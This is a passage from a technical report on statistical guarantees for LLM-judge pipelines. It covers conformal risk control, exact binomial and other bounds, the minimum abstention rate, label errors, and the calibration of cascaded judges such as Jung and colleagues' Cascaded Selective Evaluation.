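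This means that users have to check LEC's average error rate on their own data. It doesn't contradict the TriviaQA results, where the confidence scores were informative and the calibration sets were large.

### Stability and the quality of the ranking

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the requirement of a one-directional loss with *stability*. A rule is stable if removing one calibration case hardly changes its threshold. Including the new case in the calibration set would then have led to nearly the same threshold, so the new case is almost equivalent to a calibration case. The expected loss can exceed the target by at most a stability term, β, which measures how much the loss changes when one case is removed.

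For accepting and escalating answers, the paper bounds this term by

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking of all the cases when any one case is removed and the threshold is recomputed. Only cases between the old and new thresholds are treated differently, and the loss on each changes by at most the larger of α and 1 − α. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% target and an average K of three, β is about 0.5%.

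A good ranking makes K small. As the threshold falls, the error rate of the accepted answers rises steadily and crosses the target only once, so removing a case shifts the crossing point by only a few places. With a poor ranking, the error rate can stay near the target for hundreds of places, and removing a single case can move the threshold from one end of that stretch to the other. Angelopoulos shows that the average K is at most the expected number of places at which the running error rate falls within a thin band just above the target.

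In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% accuracy target, resampling the calibration set gave an estimated β of 0.006. Accuracy among accepted cases was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one, while learn-then-test was much more conservative. The paper does not prove that estimating β this way is reliable.

The term β limits the excess in the score, not in the accepted error rate. To convert one into the other, the user has to divide by coverage:

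accepted error rate ≤ α + β / coverage

With β at 0.006, that adds 1.2 points if the pipeline accepts half of all cases and 12 points if it accepts one in twenty. The paper's corollary for accepted answers leaves out the division by the acceptance rate, but the noise example shows that it is necessary. In that example, the rule accepts so few cases that β shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, but the error rate among accepted answers stays ten points above the target.

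The same difficulty with coverage arises in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026). Its guarantee needs no stability assumption but weakens as the number of candidate thresholds, m, grows. The expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration cases, and the paper proves that this rate cannot be improved in general for its selection rule. For 100 thresholds and a loss between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 5.6 points with 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. When the method is applied to the score for accepted answers, the excess must also be divided by coverage. With a 10% target and 50% coverage, 1,000 calibration cases would guarantee only an accepted error rate of about 21% or less, which is too loose to be useful.

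*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a procedure that lets the user set a minimum coverage as well as a target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the setting it chooses meets both. If no setting can be shown to meet both, the procedure reports that the request is infeasible. Because the guarantee holds with high probability, it loses the smaller margin that an average guarantee allows, but it handles graded losses (such as the share of an image labelled wrongly), for which the binomial test does not work. The procedure accepted 22 percentage points more than a standard bound on one image-labelling task and did worse than that bound on another.

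Lin and Dong's guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Their rule requires the average score to pass, with a small margin, at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate. This removes thresholds that pass by chance after stricter ones have failed, but it brings back the starting-point trap, because the rule accepts nothing if the strictest candidate fails. At a 10% target, that candidate must accept at least nine calibration cases if all are correct, or 19 if one is wrong. With a 15% target, they measured average error rates of 14.3% and 13.8% on two question-answering datasets.

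### Guarantees for a batch

One valid on-average guarantee, from work on screening, comes close to the accepted error rate, but it applies to a batch of new cases rather than to a fixed threshold. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) wanted to pick promising drug candidates from a library in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They first tried conformal prediction with 90% reliability, selecting each molecule whose prediction set contained only the label "active". The sets contained the right label 90% of the time across the whole library, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Even at 99% reliability, more than 35% were inactive.

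Their solution compares each new case with the errors in the calibration set. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, adapt it to the outputs of language models, including answers to questions and reports on X-ray images. For each new output, they calculate a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration outputs with at least this confidence) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few wrong outputs in the calibration set had confidence as high as this one's. The chance that a new output is wrong and has a p-value of t or less is at most t, by the same counting argument as before.

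The procedure then applies a standard method by Benjamini and Hochberg to a batch of m new outputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the k outputs with the smallest p-values. The guarantee covers the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This share counts as zero when the batch has no accepted outputs.

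In other words, the procedure accepts as many outputs as it can while the p-value of the last one accepted, divided by the batch's coverage k/m, is at most α. That p-value estimates accepted errors per query, with the same added 1 as in conformal risk control. Suppose the support company processes 200 new verdicts with roughly the same spread of confidence as its 500 labelled ones. At a confidence of 0.80, the p-value is 33/501, or 6.6%. If the company accepts 132 of the 200, the limit on the p-value is 10% × 132/200, also 6.6%. The company would therefore accept about two-thirds of the batch, as with LEC, but this procedure has a proof.

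The proof works because a batch with no accepted answers counts as having an error rate of zero. When confidence scores are unrelated to correctness and the base error rate is 20%, this procedure also accepts answers that are wrong 20% of the time. To keep the average at 10% or less, it must accept nothing in at least half of all batches. A user who looks only at batches with accepted answers would still see a 20% error rate.

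How useful the guarantee is depends on batch size. With a single new case, the procedure accepts it if its p-value is at most α, which is the same as conformal risk control, and the false discovery rate is the chance of accepting an error. Bai and Jin (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that the false discovery rate approaches the accepted error rate as batches grow. They add that the accepted error rate is difficult to control with a finite sample and no assumptions about the model. Their method extends both the single-case and the batch guarantee to graded losses, such as how far a generated X-ray report differs from an expert's.

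A company answering customers live can't wait for 200 queries to arrive before replying to the first. The batch procedure suits work that accumulates better, such as sorting a week's closed conversations or labelling an archive.

### When an average is enough

Bai and Jin recommend the per-query guarantee for users who have a fixed limit on total harm, and the batch guarantee for users who want to use only low-risk outputs. If the support company has a fixed limit, it could use conformal risk control and accept far more answers than with learn-then-test.

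The guarantee also has to be averaged over many calibration sets in practice, as happens when a company calibrates afresh for each product or each month. Reusing one calibration set for a hundred batches does not average out its errors, because every batch gets the same threshold. In an object-detection test by Aldirawi and colleagues, standard conformal risk control had an average loss close to the target but exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits, so a company that relies on one threshold could easily exceed its target.

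Learn-then-test remains the safer choice for controlling the accepted error rate at a single lasting threshold, and its extra margin shrinks as labels accumulate. With 2,000 accepted cases instead of 100, the exact test at a 10% target allows 182 errors (9.1%) and LEC allows 199 (just under 10%). Even a small margin can reduce coverage if the error rate rises slowly as the threshold falls, which would explain why LEC still gained almost ten points on TriviaQA with 4,000 calibration questions. A user who wants those extra answers can use LEC's threshold as a candidate and measure its error rate on fresh labelled cases before relying on it. A single binomial test is valid for this check because the threshold is fixed before the new labels arrive.

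## How many labelled examples are needed, and which targets are out of reach?

The number of labels a company needs depends mainly on its target and on how many cases the pipeline accepts. Some targets can't be reached with any number of labels, because the model makes too many mistakes or the labels contain too many errors.

### The smallest sample that can pass

Suppose every accepted calibration case is right. If the true accepted error rate were exactly α, then n accepted cases would all be right with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The test certifies the threshold only if this probability is at most δ, which requires

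n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 10%, the minimum is 22 accepted cases for a 10% target, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. For a small target α, the minimum is roughly 2.3/α, so halving the target doubles the number. The minimum is less sensitive to δ. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% cuts the allowed chance that the guarantee fails to a tenth but only doubles the minimum, from 22 to 44 for a 10% target.

The accepted cases usually include some errors. The next table shows how many accepted cases the exact binomial test then requires, again with δ at 10%.

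| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 4 | 78 | 158 | 798 |
| 8 | 128 | 258 | 1,297 |

The last row is a sensible plan for a model whose true error rate is half the target. With that many accepted cases, the model has about an 80% chance of making eight errors or fewer and so passing. A model whose error rate is closer to the target needs far more cases. If the true rate is 8% and the target is 10%, it needs about 1,000 accepted cases for the same chance of passing.

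Bates and colleagues instead suggest collecting enough cases for the upper bound to come within 10% of the true rate. They estimate from simulations that this takes about 1,000 cases for a 10% limit and 10,000 for a 0.1% limit. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, 10,000 cases is too few. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 cases contain about ten errors, and the exact bound for ten errors is 0.15%, which is 50% above the true rate.

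The table counts accepted cases, not all the cases in the calibration set. If a threshold accepts one case in five, getting 258 accepted cases requires drawing about 1,290 cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies systems that check scientific claims, proves an error bound that also depends on the number of accepted cases, and notes that estimates become unstable at very low coverage.

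However, the company doesn't have to label all 1,290 cases. It can run the model on them and ask its staff to label only those whose confidence is at or above the lowest threshold it plans to test. The test doesn't use labels from the other cases, and choosing which cases to label by confidence alone doesn't bias it.

### Splitting the data costs more than splitting δ

The Bonferroni correction divides δ among several tests. With a 10% target, the minimum number of error-free cases is 22 for a single test at δ = 10%, 44 for ten tests at 1% each, and 66 for a hundred tests at 0.1% each. The number grows slowly because the same cases can serve for every test.

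If the company wants a separate threshold for each of ten topics, it needs at least 22 accepted cases per topic, or 220 in total. If all ten guarantees must hold together with 90% probability, it needs 44 per topic, or 440 in total. Later models in a cascade also have fewer cases available because they receive only the cases that earlier models escalate. If the first model accepts half of 500 cases and the second accepts half of the rest, the second threshold is based on 125 accepted cases.

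Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, tried to certify each group separately in a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant into eight types. Accepted errors could make up at most 10% of queries. Only the largest group, with 167 calibration cases, obtained a guarantee. The other seven had between 32 and 78 cases, and Basu concludes that a group needs about 120. That figure comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is loose. With the exact bound, 22 cases with no accepted errors would be enough.

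Some guarantees depend on only one kind of labelled example. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose among several prompts for a model that blocks malicious requests, and they limit the share of attacks that get through. They use the Bonferroni correction and compute an exact bound for each prompt from the attacks alone. With 20 prompts and both α and δ at 10%, certifying a prompt would take at least 51 attacks, all blocked, however many harmless requests the calibration set contained.

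### Five bounds on the same data

The exact binomial bound is one of several ways to turn an observed error rate into an upper limit. The five in the table all assume independent cases, but they give very different upper limits for 5 errors in 100 accepted cases with δ at 10%.

| Bound | Losses it can handle | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | any between 0 and 1 | 17.4% |
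| Hoeffding | any between 0 and 1 | 15.7% |
| Betting, with the best constant stake | any between 0 and 1 | 11.1% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | any between 0 and 1 | 10.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) | right or wrong only | 9.1% |

With a 10% target, only the exact bound would certify this threshold.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate, whatever the data. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that this amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, the highest possible, which is the variance of a fair coin flip. Errors that occur 5% of the time have a variance of less than 0.05, so the margin is much wider than necessary.

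The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data, which adds the term 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). In the example, that term alone is 7.1 percentage points. It shrinks quickly as the sample grows, so the bound works best with many cases and few errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates when this bound becomes tighter than a slightly looser version of Hoeffding's bound. With δ at 10%, it is never tighter below 35 cases. To be tighter, it needs an error rate below about 6% with 120 cases, or below about 18% with 600.

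Hoeffding–Bentkus, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use in learn-then-test, takes the smaller of two p-values. One comes from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The other is the binomial probability multiplied by e (about 2.7). Multiplying by e makes it also valid for graded losses, such as the share of fields a model fills in wrongly.

Betting bounds, developed by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), treat the test as a game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each accepted case being right. With a 10% target and a stake of one half, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the odds are fair or worse, and the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most one in ten. Reaching ten units therefore certifies the threshold at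 a δ of 10%. The gambler can adjust the stake after each case, so the method can adapt to the variance. Later work such as *STaR-Bets* (2025) looks for betting strategies that give tighter limits on small samples.

In simulations with samples of 100 to 10,000, Bates and colleagues found the betting bound tightest for every graded loss they tried. They say the exact bound should always be used for right-or-wrong losses. Basu states that the betting bound is provably tighter than the exact bound, but the paper's results contradict this. On the digital-assistant data, with 549 calibration cases and a limit of 1% accepted errors per query, the exact bound gave 48.5% coverage and the betting bound gave 6%. At a 5% limit, both gave 83.9% and the Hoeffding bound gave 51.5%.

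*COIN* (2025), a method for question answering, offers Hoeffding's bound as an alternative because the exact bound takes longer to compute over many thresholds. The time saved is rarely worth the lost coverage, since a spreadsheet can calculate the exact bound for hundreds of thresholds.

### The abstention floor

A better bound can't help when the model is wrong too often. Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 queries wrong, a base error rate of 24%, and the target error rate among accepted answers is 10%. The 760 correct answers must make up at least 90% of the accepted answers, so the pipeline can accept at most 760/0.9, or about 844. It must refuse the other 156, even if it can identify wrong answers perfectly.

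The general argument takes two steps. Let μ be the base error rate and c the share of cases accepted. The accepted cases contribute at most αc to the overall error rate, and the refused cases contribute at most 1 − c, which happens when all of them are wrong. So μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), and rearranging gives

share refused ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For a μ of 0.24 and an α of 0.10, this is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, express the same limit in terms of accuracy. With a perfect ranking, accuracy at coverage c is the model's overall accuracy divided by c when c exceeds that overall accuracy.

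The floor applies to one model's outputs. In a cascade, a stronger model may still answer the refused cases, and replacing the first model with a better one lowers μ. In Kotte's figures for finding names in news articles, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% and one with 3 billion had 42%, so their floors for a 10% target are 15.6% and 35.6%. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the average loss across five models was 80%, so meeting the same target would require refusing at least 78% of answers.

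A company can calculate the floor on the refusal rate before calibrating anything, but it needs labels for a random sample of all cases, including those the model isn't confident about. The estimate also has sampling error. With 1,000 labels and δ at 10%, Kotte's correction lowers the floor by 4.3 percentage points, so a company that observes a base error rate of 24% can conclude only that the pipeline must refuse at least 11.3% of cases.

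Real pipelines have to refuse more queries than the floor because their confidence scores rank some right answers below wrong ones. Suppose the more confident half of the 1,000 queries has 40 errors and the other half has 200, and that within each half the scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The pipeline can accept all of the first half, which has an error rate of 8%, and about 33 queries from the second before the overall error rate reaches 10%. It must refuse the other 467, about three times the floor.

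Only the order of the scores matters. Temperature scaling, which makes a model's stated probabilities more realistic, mostly preserves that order, so Rabanser and Papernot conclude that higher coverage requires a score that reorders the cases. With graded losses, the pipeline must also refuse more outputs if the loss is spread thinly over many of them, because refusing a partly wrong output removes less loss. Kotte gives an example with an average loss of 50% and a target of 25%. If every output is either perfect or worthless, the pipeline must refuse a third of them. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it must refuse half.

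### Certification in practice

Kotte tested how often certification succeeds on eight datasets, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data into the structured format JSON, answering questions and solving multiple-choice problems. Combining models, datasets, up to six confidence scores and four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%) gave 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing, and set δ to 10%.

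Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting test 80. Each method certified every configuration that the one before it did. No certified configuration missed its target on the test data. Over five splits of the data, each method had one miss, out of 261, 361 and 409 certificates respectively. These miss rates are far below the 10% that δ allows, which suggests that the tests are more cautious than necessary.

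Most of the certificates came from one easy task, JSON extraction, which had an average loss of about 3%. It accounted for 47 of Hoeffding's 51 certificates, 65 of Bernstein's 72 and 72 of the betting test's 80. Kotte notes that the task's documents follow templates, which may make it unusually regular. On the other seven datasets, the three bounds certified 4, 7 and 8 of 628 configurations, respectively.

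Kotte attributes these low numbers mainly to the abstention floor, since the average loss on the other seven datasets was between 33% and 80%. But the testing procedure also contributed. It uses fixed-sequence testing, starting at the highest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration cases. With 20 accepted cases, the paper's version of Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of 27.4 percentage points, so it cannot certify even a 20% target when all 20 are right, and neither can the other two tests. The table shows how many cases the first threshold must accept, with no errors, for the procedure to move on to the next one.

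| Test | 20% target | 15% target | 10% target | 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding (Kotte's version) | 38 | 67 | 150 | 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 36 | 48 | 71 | 141 |
| Betting (Kotte's version) | 26 | 33 | 49 | 95 |
| Exact binomial | 11 | 15 | 22 | 45 |

A configuration could therefore succeed only if its first threshold accepted far more than 20 cases. This happens when many outputs tie for the top score. For example, one score is the fraction of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer, so it takes at most eleven values. When scores are more spread out, the procedure stops at the first threshold, however good the model is. The JSON dataset has only about 360 calibration cases, so Hoeffding could not certify any configuration there at a 5% target. At that target, Bernstein certified 9 of the 22 JSON configurations and betting certified 12.

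The totals of 51, 72 and 80 therefore depend on the starting rule as well as the models and the bounds, and they probably understate how many configurations the data could support. Kotte also tried Hoeffding–Bentkus, which can pass with 20 error-free cases at the 15% and 20% targets. It certified 94 configurations, including all that the other tests had certified, and over the five splits it missed the target in 6 of 479. Starting at a higher count, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem. At a 10% target, the exact test can pass with two errors in 52 accepted cases.

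Looser targets helped with the harder tasks. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the configurations for finding names, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. The Hoeffding bound did better than the Bernstein bound at these looser targets because errors were common enough to make the variance high.

### Wrong and disputed labels

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that the support company's staff mislabel 4% of cases at random. At a threshold of 0.90, the pipeline accepted 200 verdicts, of which 10 were truly wrong. About 8 of the 190 right verdicts will look wrong, and one of the wrong ones may look right, so the company will count about 17 errors. The exact test allows at most 14 for a 10% target, so the threshold fails even though only 5% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

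If r is the true error rate and e the rate of random label errors on yes-or-no verdicts, the observed rate is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

Even a perfect model would seem to be wrong 4% of the time, so targets of 4% or less are out of reach for any model with a realistic error rate. More labels of the same quality won't help.

Random label errors make the result more cautious. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that prediction sets calibrated on noisy labels usually contain the right answer more often than promised, except in a few cases of adversarial noise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the right threshold when a known share of labels has been replaced at random. For yes-or-no verdicts, the corrected rate is (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the probability that a verdict was flipped.

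Label errors that match the model's are dangerous because they hide its mistakes. Suppose 12 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, but the staff make the same mistake in 8 of them. The company counts 4 errors and gets an exact upper bound of 7.8%, so it certifies that the pipeline meets a 10% target when the error rate is actually 12%. Correcting for random noise makes the estimate worse, giving a negative error rate when the observed rate is 4% and the label error rate is 8%. Shared mistakes are likely when staff see the model's verdict before giving their own, or when a similar model produces the labels.

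A simple safeguard works for both kinds of label error. A wrong verdict either disagrees with its label or has a wrong label. Among accepted cases, the true error rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate plus the label error rate. If a careful audit shows that no more than 3% of those labels are wrong, the company can keep the true error rate to 10% by certifying disagreement at 7%.

People can disagree about a label without any of them being wrong. When several people have judged the same pair of texts, Jung and colleagues use the majority choice. Suppose three people judge each of 100 accepted verdicts, and they are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. If the model disagrees with the majority in five of the split cases and none of the unanimous ones, its error rate is 5%, but a person picked at random from the three would disagree with it 11.7% of the time. The guarantee covers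 agreement with the majority, so a company that needs individual customers to agree should calibrate on individual judgments.

Dropping disputed cases from the calibration set is worse. The company would then see no errors in 70 accepted verdicts and calculate an exact bound of 3.2%, but in use the model would still disagree with the majority on 5% of the verdicts it accepts.

### Repeated and unrepresentative cases

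Twenty-two copies of one easy question, all answered correctly, meet the minimum for a 10% target but provide the evidence of a single case. Related cases have a weaker version of this problem. If n cases come in groups of m and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual approximation for their effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the company's 200 accepted verdicts come from 40 conversations with five messages each, and the correlation within a conversation is 0.45, the value found earlier for several answers to one problem. The effective sample size is then 71, and the same 5% error rate would mean three or four errors. With 71 cases, the exact test is passed with three errors and failed with four, whereas 200 independent cases with 10 errors pass easily.

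The earlier remedy of taking one message from each conversation means the company certifies an error rate in which long conversations count no more than short ones. If errors are concentrated in long conversations, the error rate per message will be higher than the certified rate. Drawing messages at random from a much larger pool, so that few come from the same conversation, avoids both this problem and the one the remedy was meant to fix.

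Repeated questions are a problem when the sampling method causes them, for instance when the company takes all its cases from the day of a card outage. But if 30% of customers normally ask where their card is, about 30% of a random sample should be that question, and removing the duplicates would make the sample less representative.

The mix of cases matters as much as their number. Suppose accepted verdicts are wrong 3% of the time on card questions and 15% of the time on debt questions. A calibration set with nine card questions for every debt question gives an error rate of 4.2%. If live traffic contains equal numbers of both, the rate is 9%. A larger calibration set with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Cases written by staff or taken from a public benchmark carry the same risk. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another,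 the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. The company should spread its random sample of recent queries over several weeks and run it through the model and prompt it will use.

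## How can a chain of model judges guarantee agreement with people?

A stronger judge can take on some of the cases in which a cheap judge has low confidence. The stronger judge needs its own threshold, and the user needs a guarantee that covers the verdicts of both. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., ICLR 2025) introduced Cascaded Selective Evaluation, a method that provides such a guarantee for a chain of any length.

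The method is designed for comparing answers. Each case is a question with two answers, and its label is the answer that most human annotators preferred. The user chooses α and δ, and the guarantee is that

P(verdict matches the majority preference | the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. This is a high-probability guarantee on the accepted error rate, with a disagreement counted as an error. The paper states its targets as agreement, so a target of 90% agreement means an α of 10%.

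### Calibrating one judge after another

The user orders the judges from cheapest to strongest and gives each an equal share of the failure probability, which is δ/M for M judges. The calibration then has four steps:

1. Run the first judge on the whole calibration set and choose its threshold by fixed-sequence testing, using δ/M instead of δ.
2. Remove the cases that this judge accepts.
3. Calibrate the next judge on the remaining cases in the same way.
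4. Continue to the last judge. The cascade abstains on whatever that judge doesn't accept.

The second step matters because the second judge receives only the cases that the first one escalated. A strong model that is wrong on 5% of all cases may be wrong on 12% of those a weaker model escalated, and calibrating on the full set would underestimate that error rate.

Suppose the support company adds a large model behind its small one, with both α and δ still at 10%. Each model gets half of δ, or 5%. The small model's sequence starts at 0.90, which passes with 10 errors in 200 accepted verdicts. The next candidate, 0.85, narrowly fails, so the small model uses 0.90 and escalates the other 300 cases. Say the large model's lowest certified threshold accepts 150 of them with 8 errors, the most the exact test allows at 5%. The cascade then accepts 350 of the 500 cases, a coverage of 70%, compared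 with 52% for the small model alone.

If no threshold passes for one of the judges, that judge escalates every case. The cascade still works, but the user has allocated a share of δ to a judge that contributes no verdicts.

### From single judges to the whole chain

Let Rᵢ be the true error rate of judge i on the cases it accepts, and wᵢ the share of all accepted verdicts that come from it. The error rate of the cascade is then

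R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_M R_M

Since the weights add up to 1, R is a weighted average of the judges' error rates and cannot exceed the highest of them. The cascade can therefore miss its target only if at least one judge does. Each judge misses with probability at most δ/M, so the chance that any of the M judges misses is at most M × δ/M = δ. This last step is the union bound, which the Bonferroni correction also uses.

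The argument shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every judge meets the target separately, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem states. It is also cautious, because the cascade can meet the target even when one judge misses it. Suppose the target is a 10% error rate, and the small model gives four sevenths of the accepted verdicts with a 6% error rate while the large model gives the rest with 11%. The large model misses the target, but the cascade's error rate is 8.1%.

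As before, sharing δ among the judges requires few extra cases. With three judges and a δ of 10%, the minimum number of error-free cases for a 10% target rises from 22 to 33 for each judge. The shares can be unequal, as long as the user fixes them in advance and they add up to δ.

### Two gaps in the published proof

The union bound assumes that each judge's guarantee holds. As explained earlier, Jung and colleagues' proof for a single judge has a gap, because it applies a bound for a fixed threshold to a threshold that was selected. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already given the argument about the first bad candidate, which fixes the proof without changing the algorithm.

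The second gap is that, for the later judges, the proof treats the cases the first judge escalates as a fresh random sample, even though the same calibration set determined which cases were escalated.

In the company's example, the small model's sequence stopped at 0.85 because the model was wrong on 8 of the 60 cases with confidence between 0.85 and 0.90. All 60 then went into the large model's calibration sample. If the small model had happened to make slightly fewer errors, 0.85 would have passed and the large model would never have been tested on those cases. A verdict has only two options, so when the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. A sample with unusually many small-model errors can therefore have unusually few large-model errors, which makes the large model's error rate look lower than it is. If the two models usually make the same mistakes, the bias is in the other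 direction and safely makes the test stricter.

The bias affects only those 60 cases. The decision to stop at 0.85 used only cases with a confidence of 0.85 or more, so the other 240 escalated cases are still a random sample of cases below that level. If the candidate thresholds are closely spaced, the affected band may contain just one case. The effect is probably small in practice, but a strict guarantee needs a correction, and several are available.

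The most obvious option is a fresh split, which gives each judge its own labelled cases. If the company divided its 500 cases in half, the small model would have about 100 accepted cases with 5 errors at a threshold of 0.90. The chance of 5 or fewer errors at a true error rate of 10% is 5.8%, so the threshold would fail at the 5% level and the small model would probably end up with no threshold. Collecting new labels works better. The company can run both models on another 500 queries and label only those that the small model escalates and the large model is confident about, which would take about 150 labels.

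The company can also repair the test without new labels by sending every case with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.90 straight to its staff, both in calibration and in use. This keeps the 60 borderline cases away from the large model, whose test is then valid because it uses only the 240 unaffected cases. If the large model would have accepted half of the borderline cases, coverage falls by six percentage points. Spacing the candidate thresholds more closely would reduce this loss.

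The company can also keep all 300 cases and make the large model's test stricter. The small model's calibration has five possible outcomes, because it selects either one of the four candidate thresholds or none. Dividing the large model's 5% equally among these outcomes gives a test at the 1% level, which is valid whichever outcome occurs. At that level, a threshold that accepts 150 cases passes only if they contain at most 6 errors, so the threshold in the example would fail.

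### Results with judges of 2023–24

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The cascade estimated confidence by averaging several predictions, each made after the model had seen examples of human choices. The models date from 2023–24 and are far weaker than current ones, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of what a cascade could do today.

The runs mentioned earlier used three datasets. TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of online posts, Chatbot Arena contains pairs of chatbot answers to real users, and Auto-J is a smaller benchmark for model judges. The runs used a δ of 10%, 500 calibration examples (392 for Auto-J) and 1,000 random splits. A run succeeded if agreement on the judged pairs reached the target.

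The researchers compared the cascade with four simpler approaches. In the first, GPT-4 judged every pair. In the second, it judged only the pairs where its confidence was at least the target agreement, which would be enough if confidence matched accuracy. The third applied that rule to all three judges in sequence, and the fourth used the obvious method for each judge alone.

| Method | TL;DR, 90% target: coverage / successful runs | Chatbot Arena, 85% target: coverage / successful runs | Auto-J, 80% target: coverage / successful runs |
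|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 2.4% |
| Three judges, confidence taken at face value | 64.6% / 0% | 79.7% / 0.3% | 84.4% / 0.8% |
| Obvious method, Mistral-7B | 5.6% / 54.7% | 0% / 0% | 12.1% / 54.3% |
| Obvious method, GPT-3.5 | 9.4% / 79.0% | 40.5% / 57.2% | 27.9% / 52.1% |
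| Obvious method, GPT-4 | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% |
| Cascaded Selective Evaluation | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

The cascade was the only method to succeed in at least 90% of runs, and its coverage was close to that of GPT-4 with an uncorrected threshold. Stricter targets reduced coverage steeply. On TL;DR, the cascade judged 96.0% of pairs at a target of 70% agreement, 77.9% at 80% and 28.9% at 95%.

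Mistral-7B accepted no pairs on Chatbot Arena with the obvious method but gave 23.7% of the cascade's verdicts there, or 15% of all pairs. This is puzzling because any threshold that passes the exact test also has an observed error rate within the limit. With the same confidence score, the obvious method should have accepted at least as many pairs as the cascade's first judge. The baselines presumably used a different score, in which case the table doesn't isolate the effect of the statistical test.

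Agreement was also closer to the target than the published procedure should allow. At the average coverage on TL;DR, the three judges would accept about 79, 79 and 121 of the 500 calibration pairs. If each judge gets a third of δ, the exact test permits two, two and five errors among those pairs, or about 3% overall. Some thresholds pass by luck, so the error rate on new pairs would be somewhat higher. But the average agreement in Jung and colleagues' runs was 90.9%, an error rate of 9.1%. Such a small margin over the target would be normal with thousands of calibration examples or a more lenient test. Anyone who follows the published procedure with 500 labels should expect higher agreement and lower coverage than the table shows.

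### What the cascade costs

At a target of 80% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, the cascade judged 77.6% of the pairs and cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 about every pair once. A weaker cascade replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, and used GPT-3.5 as the last judge. It judged 68.3% of the pairs and cost 12.6% as much as the same GPT-4 baseline. Both cascades reached the target in over 90% of runs, while GPT-4 alone, which averaged 77.8% agreement, reached it in 13.9%. A cascade of weak judges can therefore have the same guarantee as one with a strong judge, but it judges fewer pairs.

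These costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, so running the Mistral models counts as free. They also leave out the cost of the people who would have to judge the remaining pairs.

The savings were much smaller at a stricter target. At 85% agreement, a cascade that asked each judge for one prediction per pair cost 65.5% as much as GPT-4 but judged only 60.9% of pairs, so each verdict cost slightly more than one from GPT-4. The main results came from a version that averaged five predictions. It judged 63.2% of pairs but cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. The paper claims a 40% saving by comparing this version with a GPT-4 judge that also makes five predictions per pair.

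A judge's share of the accepted verdicts can understate its cost, because the judge also processes pairs it doesn't decide. On Chatbot Arena at the 85% target, GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, which cover 11% of all pairs. It also processed the 37% of pairs on which the cascade abstained, so it ran on almost half of all pairs. Abstentions cost the most because they pass through every judge and still need a person.

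### Later tests and the blame on confidence

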